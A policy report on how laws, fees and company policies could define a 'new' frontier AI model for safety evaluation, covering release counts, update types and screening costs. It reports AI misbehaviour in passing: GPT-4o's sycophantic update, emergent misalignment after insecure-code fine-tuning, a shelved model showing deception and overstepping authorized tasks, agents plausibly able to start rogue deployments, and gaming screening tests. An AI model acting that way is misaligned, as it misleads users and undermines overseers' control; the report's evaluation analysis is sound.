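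The OpenAI dates come from its *Changelog* (2026) and *Model Release Notes* (2026). The Anthropic dates come from its *Release notes* (2026) and the dated model names in its *Model deprecations*. Google (2026) keeps a log of changes to the Gemini API, the service through which developers use its models, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the entries since late October.

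"Cheaper versions" in the table are:

- OpenAI's mini, nano, Terra and Luna models, and Sol once the more expensive Astra existed;
- Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models, and Opus once Fable existed;
- Google's Flash, Flash-Lite, Hydrogen and Neon models.

| Kind of release | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First top model of a new generation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Later top model in the same generation | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
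| Cheaper version | 15 | 10 | 12 | 37 |
| All releases | 26 | 19 | 18 | 63 |
| Released in 2026 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 37 |

Releases went from one every two weeks in 2025 to one every nine days in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, and from December 15 it will send all requests for Argon to a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon. An evaluation that started on launch day and took six weeks, as in the earlier example, would last for two-thirds of Argon's nine weeks on the market.

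The size of a fee depends heavily on which models it covers. To raise $100 million from the 2026 releases, an evaluator could charge $2.7 million for each of the 37 models. Charging only for top models would require 14 fees of $7.1 million, and charging only for the first top model of a generation would require three fees of $33 million, one from each company.

It would be risky to assume that cheaper versions need less testing. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Claude Fable 5.1 and said it performed at Fable 5.1's level on most work. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) likewise advertised "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost. These are marketing claims, but a developer that makes them can hardly argue that its cheaper model is too weak to need testing.

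### Releases outside the count

OpenAI also released at least 17 specialized models in the same period. Eight were for coding, and the others were for web search, operating a computer, long research tasks, biology and cybersecurity. Another five were "pro" versions, which use more computing power on each answer.

OpenAI changed models at least 12 times without renaming them. Five of those changes were to *chat-latest*, a name that points to whichever model ChatGPT is currently using, so customers who request it may get a different model from one month to the next.

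Developers also sell dated snapshots, which are fixed copies that let customers stay with one version. Google offered builds of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated March 25, May 6 and June 5, 2025, before it released a stable version that June. When the May build came out, Google redirected requests for the March build to it, so a customer who asked for the old snapshot by its date could receive the new model.

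Anthropic had four models that ordinary customers could not use, all called Mythos. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe Mythos 5.1, for example, as available to participants in Project Glasswing, a program that gives selected organizations access to help them secure their software.

Adding the specialized, restricted and "pro" models and the unnumbered updates brings the 2026 total to more than 50. That is a minimum, because outsiders can't count changes that a developer doesn't announce. The developers' own lists also have gaps. For example, Anthropic's help-center notes omit Fable 5.2, a top model that the company announced in *Claude Fable 5.2*. A regulator would need developers to report their releases under a common definition.

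### Did the base model change?

The three companies almost never say in their release notes whether a new version has a new base model. A change from 5.1 to 5.2 could mean that, or a few more weeks of training on the old one. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is an exception, since OpenAI described it as a step forward in scaling up pretraining, the initial training run. For most other releases, customers get a list of improvements and a price.

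Developers disclose more when a new product is closely related to an old one. OpenAI said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to o3's safety report instead of writing another. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber as a "post-training version" of Gemini 3.8 Flash, meaning that Google trained the existing model further for cybersecurity.

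A model's name can also stay the same when its training data changes. In January 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, moving its knowledge cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. OpenAI must have trained the model further on newer material, but customers still saw the name GPT-4o.

A fee charged only for new base models would therefore depend on information that developers currently keep to themselves. The evaluator would need access to training records, or a rule requiring developers to disclose them.

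### What can change without a new base model

In *further reinforcement learning*, a developer has a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The scores might come from a program that checks whether code runs, or from another model that grades answers. This can make the model much better at tasks where success is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. It can also teach the model bad habits if the scoring accidentally rewards them.

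*Distillation* trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model costs less to run and may keep much of the larger one's skill at the chosen tasks. GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, which OpenAI released for voice applications in July 2026, is a distilled model. A distilled model has different parameters from the larger one, so an evaluator can't assume that it learned to refuse the same requests.

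*Longer reasoning* does not change the model's parameters. The model writes more intermediate steps before it answers, which costs more but often solves harder problems. Developers sell this as a setting or as a separate product, such as o3-pro, and they sometimes adjust it after launch. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the default thinking time for GPT-5.2 and mistakenly lowered the "extended" setting too, an error it corrected on February 4. Anyone who tested the extended setting before the correction would have measured a weaker system under the same name.

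*New tools* let a model act on its answers. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and five weeks later added a tool for operating browsers, phones and desktop computers. A safety evaluation from launch week could have tested what the model would write about breaking into an account, but not what it would do with that tool.

*Altered safeguards* change which abilities users can reach. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It suspended Fable 5 three days later, after the government imposed export controls, and restored access on July 1 with updated cybersecurity safeguards. Safeguards can also vary by customer. In September, Google Cloud began offering verified organizations several Claude models without the usual restrictions on defensive cybersecurity work, under the same names as the versions other customers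 use.

*Customers' fine-tuning* produces variants that the developer may never examine. Google Cloud lets customers run reinforcement learning on Gemini models with their own scoring rules, and OpenAI introduced a similar service in May 2025. One release can lead to thousands of variants, far too many for an evaluator to test individually. The evaluator would have to test how the original model responds to fine-tuning or rely on the developer to screen customers' training data.

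Some improvements don't involve any of this. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster for API customers by improving the software that runs it, and said the model's parameters had not changed. The added speed could still matter to an evaluator studying automated attacks, which benefit from it, but a fee for a full new evaluation would be hard to justify.

### Small changes with large effects

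On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and described part of the update as "subtle changes" to how the model responded. It withdrew the update four days later because the model had become overly agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. The model had praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI did not assign a new version number for the update or its withdrawal.

In a follow-up post that May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favored flattering answers. The update had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update. An outside evaluator without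 a test for sycophancy might also have missed the problem.

OpenAI had a similar problem in June 2025 with a new snapshot of o4-mini, intended only to improve the length of responses. Its automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content, and it withdrew the snapshot within a week. This is a good argument for monitoring models after release, since few people would expect a change in response length to need a safety review.

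Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

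The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. That model did not become hostile in the same way, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered as well as the code itself. A reviewer who checked only the subject of the training data could have missed the difference. The group's 2026 paper in Nature, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

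These rates come from questions chosen to bring out the problem, so ordinary users would probably see it less often. But the experiment is strong evidence that fine-tuned variants shouldn't be exempted just because their training was brief or narrow. The researchers used a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to customers, and 6,000 examples is tiny compared with the data used to train a base model.

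Dangerous abilities can also increase quickly from one numbered version to the next. OpenAI tests cybersecurity skills partly with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. In a December 2025 post on cyber resilience, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a point release by its number, scored 76 percent in November.

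The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max specialized in coding. It could also summarize its earlier work and continue for longer, which may account for part of the gain. But someone trying to break into a computer would benefit from the gain whatever its cause. A rule that required no new evaluation until GPT-6 would have postponed the next one until September 2026.

Developers can release a new model without changing the version number. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities 15 days after Google released Argon, which is also called Gemini 4.

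A bug fix can also change a model enough to justify testing it again. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. The fix also made them better at operating computers, which they do partly by looking at the screen. OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations, and a safety evaluator who had tested computer use in those three days would have had the same reason to do so.

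Other releases have a new version number but change very little. In November 2026 OpenAI replaced its voice model GPT-Live-1 with GPT-Live-1.1, listing better pronunciation, steadier accents and more accurate transcription in multilingual conversations. The voice model can pass difficult reasoning to a separate model, which the customer chooses and the update did not affect. It would be hard to justify charging as much to evaluate this update as to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although OpenAI's description may be incomplete and a more natural voice could help scammers.

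An evaluator could run a short set of tests on every update and do a full evaluation only when the results are surprising. This would cost less than fully evaluating every update and be safer than relying on version numbers to decide which ones to evaluate, but it would still miss problems like GPT-4o's sycophancy if the short tests didn't cover them.

### Models the public never gets

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was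 authorized to do.

A fee triggered by public release would have raised nothing from GPT-6.1 Astra, and outsiders would have evaluated the model only if OpenAI had volunteered it. Outside evaluators would have learned a lot from a model that failed, even though OpenAI found the problem itself and the public never got the model. They could have checked whether their own tests detected the problem, and whether GPT-6.2 Astra fixed it or only made it harder to detect.

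A model can also do harm before release, because developers use new models in their own work. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it wrote that its staff had used early versions to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and analyze test results. A model with that kind of access might introduce errors into its successor or weaken the company's security before any customer uses it. This is also when the developer has the least experience with the model.

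The definition of "public" creates another gap. The Japanese technology site HelenTech (2026) reported that Google first offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to some cybersecurity defenders. Google made the model generally available on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), 13 days after revealing it. If only general release triggered a fee, Google would have owed it in November, and Anthropic would have owed nothing for any Mythos model. Developers restrict such models largely because they are unusually capable of causing harm, so the rule would exempt some of the models that most need testing.

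The proposed SAFE AI Act would deal with much of this, because its evaluators would also test models before internal use. Those evaluations would need funding even if a model never earned money. The FDA has a similar early stage, since a company generally needs the agency's permission to test a new drug in people. The agency funds that work from pooled fees and appropriations.

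## How do AI laws and company policies define a new model?

Most American laws on frontier AI cover a model based on the computing power used to train it, and require the developer to report again when the model is "new" or "substantially modified." Neither California's law nor the July FRONTIER Act defines "new," and California lets each developer decide what counts as a substantial modification. European rules and the companies' own policies depend more on what a model can do. That approach suits a safety evaluation better, but someone may have to run tests on a model to determine whether it needs an evaluation.

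Nobody wrote these definitions with a fee in mind. In California, a developer that calls an update "substantially modified" only has to publish a document, and the state accepts the safety report the developer would probably have released anyway. People would argue more about the wording if it triggered a bill for millions of dollars.

### Training compute

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (additions and multiplications). According to the definitions reproduced by CounselStack, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications."

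Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, and sells the result as version 5.0. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, so the law doesn't cover version 5.0. If the developer then spends 10^25 more on version 5.1, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26 and version 5.1 is a frontier model, although no single round of training reached the threshold.

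Because the total never goes down, every later version of that model will also be over the threshold, including a snapshot that only corrects a formatting error. The threshold can therefore identify which models a law should cover, but not which updates deserve a new evaluation.

New York and Illinois use much the same approach. According to Dunne (2026), the three state laws appear coordinated and share definitions, and Illinois added independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. New York's RAISE Act originally applied only to models that also cost more than $100 million in computing power. The final version follows California's law on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

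The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. California's definition has no such clause, so a developer that trains a small model from scratch on a large model's outputs may fall outside the law. If the developer instead cuts down the large model and retrains what is left, the large model's training probably counts under California's law, because the developer is modifying an existing model.

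Only a few models currently exceed 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold. The Under Secretary can raise it, which would keep the number of covered models manageable, but can't lower it. That could become a problem because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

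The European Union uses a lower threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat everything the developer does to a model after the start of its large initial training run as part of the same model's life. A point release from the original developer is therefore not a new model if it comes from the same run, however different it is, but the developer must keep assessing the model's risks throughout its life.

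A company that modifies another company's model may become responsible for the modified version. The Commission asks whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the second company can't find that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

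A third is a great deal of computing power. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a company would have to spend more than 10^25 on the modification. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o hostile with 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example had 500 tokens and the model had a trillion parameters, the fine-tuning would have taken about 1.8 × 10^19 operations. That is less than the one-third test requires by a factor of more than 500,000. The real figures for GPT-4o are not public, but they would have to be wildly different to change the conclusion.

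### "New or substantially modified"

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model." Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes a similar trigger in New York's law, and the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes one in the Illinois law.

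California lets large developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires them to explain how they decide in a published safety framework. This is a sensible start because developers know what they changed, and the legislature could hardly have listed every kind of update in advance. Publication also gives outsiders something to check, and the law prohibits materially false statements about whether a developer is complying with its framework.

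But two companies could make the same change and have different reporting duties. A developer could also narrow its rule later if it published the new version with a justification within 30 days. Neither problem matters much while the consequence is a report, but a fee would need one definition for everyone.

CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that another California law requires developers to publish documentation about their training data when they release a generative AI system or a "substantial modification" to one. That law defines the phrase as a new version, release or other update that materially changes how the system works or performs, including through retraining or fine-tuning. The definition might have worked for SB 53, which uses nearly the same words but doesn't adopt it.

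The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are allowing customers to fine-tune a model, releasing its parameters and adding a feature.

This definition doesn't mention further training. A developer could spend months on reinforcement learning that makes a model much better at breaking into computers, then offer it to the same customers through the same service, without changing how the model is deployed. But another clause suggests that further training does count, because it includes "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" in the bill's compute threshold.

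The Under Secretary could argue that the improved model needs a report because it is "new," and the sponsors probably intended that reading. But the developer would have a reasonable counterargument, and the dispute could be expensive, since the penalty for failing to publish a report is up to $1 million a day.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, uses very similar examples: enabling fine-tuning, releasing parameters and adding significant features. Together, these examples are one item on a list that also includes every frontier model the company plans to release, and updates or distilled models that show an unexpectedly large increase in ability. The bill has a similar provision for new models, but none that explicitly covers more capable updates.

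The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue criteria for substantial modifications, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill. Those criteria could settle many doubtful cases, but a regulation can't easily add a category that the statute leaves out. Trahan announced a revised bill on November 19 but released only a summary and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The final wording may differ from July's.

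The definition of "deploy" matters as much as the definition of "new." In both SB 53 and the July bill, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, even if the model isn't released publicly. The definition excludes access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model, so giving a safety tester access to test it doesn't count as deployment.

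Anthropic's restricted Mythos models would probably count as deployed under this definition, but a trigger based on general release would not cover them. The July bill would let a developer delay publishing its report on a confidential deployment made for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary by the time the deployment began. A fee could work the same way, with payment due at the first outside use even if the public did not know about the model.

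### What the model can do

Third Way, a center-left think tank, argues that policymakers should focus more on covering the most concerning capabilities than on finding the technically correct definition of a frontier model. Senator Mark Warner's bill on testing models before release, which the U.S. Senate (2026) published in July, takes roughly this approach. It applies to a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It also applies to systems that combine several models.

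The phrase "could be modified" is useful because it covers a model that refuses to help build a weapon but would do so after a few hours of fine-tuning. But without a limit on effort, it could cover almost any large model, because someone with enough data and computing power could train it to do nearly anything. A workable version would have to specify how much money or expertise the evaluator should assume an attacker has.

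The policy that Anthropic used from October 2024 to February 2026 was more precise. Anthropic did a full assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed, which it defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" on automated tests in risky areas. Effective compute measures an improvement from any source by the extra computing power that would have produced it. Six months' accumulated progress in fine-tuning and similar methods also triggered a full assessment.

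If each update multiplied effective compute by 1.5, the first three would increase it by a factor of about 3.4 and the fourth would bring that to 5.1, so only the fourth would trigger the assessment. The policy handled gradual change reasonably well because it measured from the last full assessment. But a fourfold increase could be harmless in one area and dangerous in another, depending on how close the model already was to being useful to an attacker.

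In its original framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The companies measured the same thing but chose different amounts, which suggests that the thresholds were matters of judgment. An evaluation office would have to make a similar judgment or charge each developer by the threshold it had chosen.

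The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have reason to believe that a change has materially undermined the case for considering its risks acceptable. The change might be further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. This rule covers more kinds of updates than a compute threshold, but it relies on developers to notice that their old conclusions no longer apply.

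The White House has taken the least specific approach. The June 2026 executive order that created a voluntary review of frontier models set no compute threshold and let the director of the National Security Agency choose the models, according to Crowell & Moring. Officials finished the "voluntary framework" in August but haven't published it, so developers can't look up what triggers a review. The Center for American Progress documented that the government's requests have covered at least one point release, GPT-5.6.

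When officials can decide what counts as a new model, a developer can't avoid review by choosing a version number or stopping just below a threshold. But this discretion would be a poor basis for a fee, because a company couldn't predict its bill and might suspect that officials were charging it more than its competitors.

The SAFE AI Act would require more frequent measurement than any of these policies. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI make companies specify and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, CAISI would have to measure several versions on a common scale, possibly including versions the company never sold.

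### Reviews at fixed intervals

A law can avoid defining a new model by requiring a review every few months. California requires large developers to send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The July FRONTIER Act would set the same interval for internal use, but the Under Secretary would have to agree to any other schedule. It would also require a verification organization to report on the largest developers at least every six months.

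European signatories must generally update their report on their most capable model at least every six months. Anthropic's February 2026 policy introduced company-wide risk reports every three to six months. These schedules work well for gradual changes, and a developer can't avoid them by calling an update minor.

Periodic reviews are less useful for sudden changes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released about one model a month in 2026, so a six-monthly review of one company would cover six or seven releases. A model as short-lived as Gemini 4 Argon could be released and retired between two reviews. A dangerous model released the day after a review could be in use for half a year before the next review.

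### Nine changes under five rules

The table applies a simplified version of each rule to nine common changes. Each rule is applied on its own to a developer that has already assessed an earlier model.

- **Compute:** training since the last assessment has used more than a third of the computing power behind the assessed version.
- **Capability:** the model scores notably higher than the assessed version on tests of dangerous abilities.
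- **Deployment:** the developer makes an existing model available in a significantly different way.
- **Name:** the developer sells the model under a new name or number.
- **Time:** six months have passed, and the review covers every model that the developer sells or uses.

| Change | Compute | Capability | Deployment | Name | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Yes | Usually | No | Usually | Next review |
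| Reinforcement-learning upgrade | Only if very large | If scores rise enough | No | If renumbered | Next review |
| Bug-fix snapshot | No | Seldom | No | No | Next review |
| Distilled model | Seldom | Seldom | No | Yes | Next review |
| Customer's fine-tuned variant | No | If someone tests it | Only when fine-tuning first becomes available | No | No |
| New tools, same parameters | No | If tested with the tools | Yes | No | Next review |
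| Open release of old parameters | No | No | Yes | No | Next review |
| Internal checkpoint | If trained enough | If scores rise enough | No | No | Next review, if in use |
| Renamed model | No | No | No | Yes | Next review |

The deployment rule misses a new base model, which is why laws that use it also have a separate trigger for new models. The deployment rule is the only immediate trigger that catches the release of an existing model's parameters. Releasing them doesn't change the model's scores, but it lets anyone remove the safeguards. If evaluators had already tested the model with its safeguards off and after hostile fine-tuning, they would know most of what they needed about its abilities. They would mainly have to check whether the developer's case for safety had depended on safeguards that no longer worked.

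The most important difference between these rules is how they treat reinforcement-learning upgrades. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored almost three times as high as GPT-5 on OpenAI's hacking exercises. A capability rule would require an assessment if the gain held up under comparable conditions. Whether a compute rule would require one depends on how much training OpenAI had done, which is not public. A fee for each newly named model would have applied, but only because OpenAI gave this one a new name.

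Names are also a poor guide to distilled models. A "mini" version gets its own name even if it is weaker than the assessed model in every respect. Its safeguards still deserve some attention, since they may not have survived distillation. A rule based only on capability would not cover this, because a model can become less safe without becoming more capable. GPT-4o's sycophantic update was a similar case.

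When a developer connects a model to a browser or a command line, its capability score may rise a great deal if evaluators test it with every tool that customers can use. The score stays the same if they always test the model on its own. Two evaluators using the same definition could therefore disagree about whether the model is new.

No rule in the table handles customers' variants well. Under SB 53, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model is not a frontier developer unless it has itself used, or intends to use, more computing power than the threshold. The original developer isn't deploying a new model of its own when a customer does this. So there may be thousands of variants that no one has to report on.

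This is part of a larger dispute over whether to regulate models or their uses (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Supporters of regulating models want developers to carry the burden so that users can adopt AI freely. Supporters of regulating uses want developers to be free to experiment, though Carnegie points out that their approach can be just as onerous, and often more so. For fine-tuned variants, it is more practical to put most of the burden on the developer, because a small business with a customer-service bot lacks the developer's staff and access to check for lost safeguards.

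Internal checkpoints need a more careful definition than the table suggests. A training run may save hundreds of them, most of which nobody ever uses, so testing every one would waste an evaluator's time. It would make more sense to begin testing when the developer gives a checkpoint real work, such as writing code for the company's own systems. SAFE's "internal deployment" seems meant to cover this, but the drafters would still have to distinguish a short trial by three engineers from use across the company.

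Together, the capability and deployment rules would cover most changes that should worry an evaluator, and would leave out renamed models and ordinary bug fixes. OpenAI's policy comes close to combining them. The deployment rule is fairly easy to apply, because a developer knows whether it has released a model's parameters or added a tool.

### Testing a model to see whether it needs testing

The capability half is circular because an evaluator can't know that a model has become much better at designing weapons until someone tests it, and that test is already part of the evaluation. FRONTIER's legal definition has a similar flaw. It counts a change as substantial if the change "necessitates" a risk assessment, but the developer needs to know whether the change is substantial before it knows whether it must report.

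Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, would solve this by relying on what developers expect. Some duties would not apply if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or critical risks between the model and one it had already evaluated. This test would be easy to apply and often correct, but developers' expectations are least reliable for the surprises that an evaluation should find. For example, OpenAI did not expect an update to the length of o4-mini's answers to increase flagged content.

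A better answer is to run a short screening test on each update, and a full evaluation only if the results exceed a limit. OpenAI's policy follows this sequence, with automated tests that can lead to "deep dives" by specialists. Google DeepMind has described early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds meant to be low enough to leave time to respond before a model reaches a dangerous level.

Signatories to the European Code of Practice normally have to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models. A developer can avoid this for a particular risk if it shows that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has been through the full process. Among other conditions, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the older one on lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must not know of any other difference that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

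If screening costs *s*, a full evaluation costs *F*, and a share *p* of updates fails the screening, the average cost per update is

*s* + *pF*.

Suppose a screening test costs $100,000, a full evaluation costs $2.5 million, and developers submit 50 updates a year. If 15 updates fail the screening and need a full evaluation, the office spends $5 million on screening and $37.5 million on full evaluations. The total is $42.5 million, compared with $125 million for fully evaluating every update. Screening would save money as long as fewer than 96 percent of the updates failed.

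The saving has to be weighed against the important updates that screening misses. If ten of the 50 contained an important change and the screening caught nine, one would get through each year. The office could fully evaluate a random sample of the 35 that passed, but evaluating three would cost $7.5 million and have only about a 9 percent chance of including the missed one. Random checks would show over many years whether the screening worked, but they would seldom catch a particular dangerous model in time.

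A lower limit would catch more but also lead to more unnecessary evaluations. The right limit depends partly on how much of a model's ability the short test misses. Automated tests usually give a model less time and help than a determined attacker would, so a result slightly below the danger level doesn't show that the model is safe.

The evaluator must also choose the right version for comparison. If screening allows each update to be up to 5 percent better than the previous one, five successive improvements of 4 percent will all pass, although the last version is 22 percent better than the model the evaluator fully examined. Device makers have to compare changed software with the version the FDA last cleared, and an AI evaluator could use the same rule.

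Developers will learn what a fixed screening test contains. They could train a model to do badly on those questions or, more innocently, stop paying attention to risks that the test doesn't cover. The evaluator can keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, but it's hard to keep them secret if the developer runs the test. If the evaluator runs it, developers must hand over every update, including many that turn out to be trivial, and wait at least a few hours for the result.

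## How would a fee change what AI developers submit, and which fee schedules cope best?

A fee as large as the drug application fee would hardly change how often the biggest AI developers release models, but a month's wait for each evaluation would matter a great deal to them. The fee would affect a small developer more than the wait would. An annual charge that pays for most of the evaluator's work, plus a small charge for each submission, would probably work better than a large fee per release, because it gives developers little reason to merge or rename releases and keeps the evaluator's income steady. Nobody has tried this on AI developers, so these predictions rest on arithmetic and on how developers behave now.

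### How long a developer would wait between releases

Suppose a developer improves its model steadily, and each month of work adds *v* dollars to the model's monthly value once customers have it. If the developer releases a version every *T* months, the unreleased improvements grow from nothing just after one release to *vT* dollars a month just before the next. On average the developer forgoes half of that, or *vT*/2. It also pays a fee *F* once every *T* months. Its total monthly cost is

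*F*/*T* + *vT*/2.

Frequent releases cost more in fees, and infrequent ones keep improvements from customers for longer. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*F*/*v*).

If *F* is the drug fee of $4.6 million and *v* is $100 million, the cheapest interval is 0.3 months, or about nine days. If *v* is $1 million, it is three months. These values of *v* are illustrative, since developers don't publish such a figure. The interval grows with the square root of the fee, so a fee four times as large would only double it.

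The formula also leaves out what each release already costs the developer in testing, launch work and disruption to customers, so it wrongly implies that a developer would release continuously if there were no fee. If that cost is *c*, the best interval becomes √(2(*F* + *c*)/*v*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each release about one model a month, and for a developer with *v* of $100 million, a monthly schedule makes sense if *c* is $50 million. Adding a $4.6 million fee would lengthen the interval by less than 5 percent, and the public would get about half a release fewer each year. A developer with *v* of $1 million that would otherwise release every three months has an implied *c* of $4.5 million. The fee would roughly double its cost per release and reduce its releases from four a year to fewer than three.

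Suppose the developer must also wait *L* months for an evaluation before each release. Every improvement then reaches customers *L* months later, which costs *vL* a month however often the developer releases. The table assumes a one-month wait and uses the earlier formula without *c*.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a month's improvements (illustrative) | $100 million a month | $1 million a month |
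| Cheapest interval between releases | 0.3 months | 3 months |
| Fees | $15 million a month | $1.5 million a month |
| Cost of the wait | $100 million a month | $1 million a month |
| Saving if every release counts as minor | $115 million a month | $2.5 million a month |

The last row assumes that a minor release owes no fee and skips the evaluation, so both developers would save by calling a release minor. Avoiding the wait accounts for 87 percent of the large developer's saving, so halving the fee would barely weaken its incentive to do so. For the small developer, 60 percent of the saving comes from avoiding the fee. Drug companies seem to have been more like the large developer, since the FDA's deadlines probably affected their submissions more than its fees did.

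Competition could make waiting cost more than the formula estimates. A developer that releases a month after its rival may lose customers for good, but the formula includes only a month's lost value. Improvements also arrive in jumps, so a developer would release early if it had a breakthrough and hold off if it had nothing new. However, waiting costs less if outside testing overlaps with the developer's own, and a favorable report might win over cautious customers. The formula also leaves out any harm that an early release does to the public, which is the reason for evaluating models.

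### Merging, renaming and keeping models inside

The simplest way for a developer to pay less is to combine two releases into one. An evaluator may prefer one thorough test to two hurried ones, but problems are harder to trace when many changes arrive together, as they did in OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A flat fee would also apply to a release that only repairs a safeguard, so the developer would have a reason to hold the repair until the next release it was paying for anyway. Safety repairs should therefore be free, much as the FDA let drug companies strengthen warnings without paying a fee.

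A developer could also stop giving updates new names. OpenAI changed its models at least 12 times in two years without renaming them, before any fee existed. If developers owed a fee only for named releases, they would make more unnamed updates, and customers would find it harder to know when to retest their own software.

Keeping a model inside the company for longer is a more serious problem, because some of the risk exists before release. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The fee alone would seldom persuade a large developer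 to postpone a valuable product, but a developer waiting for an evaluation would probably use the model internally in the meantime.

One answer is to define release more broadly. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts internal use as deployment. Another is to assess the whole company periodically. For the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend, METR found that this looked much more promising than assessing a single model when it goes on sale. An annual fee suits periodic assessment because it doesn't depend on what the company releases.

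A fee might also lead developers to submit fewer models for voluntary testing. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that every major American frontier lab had joined CAISI's voluntary pre-release testing. The center had completed more than 40 assessments by then, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the newest agreements cover other research as well as evaluations. Companies may find it hard to refuse the government, but if they had to pay for each evaluation, they could still submit fewer versions, submit them later and give evaluators less help.

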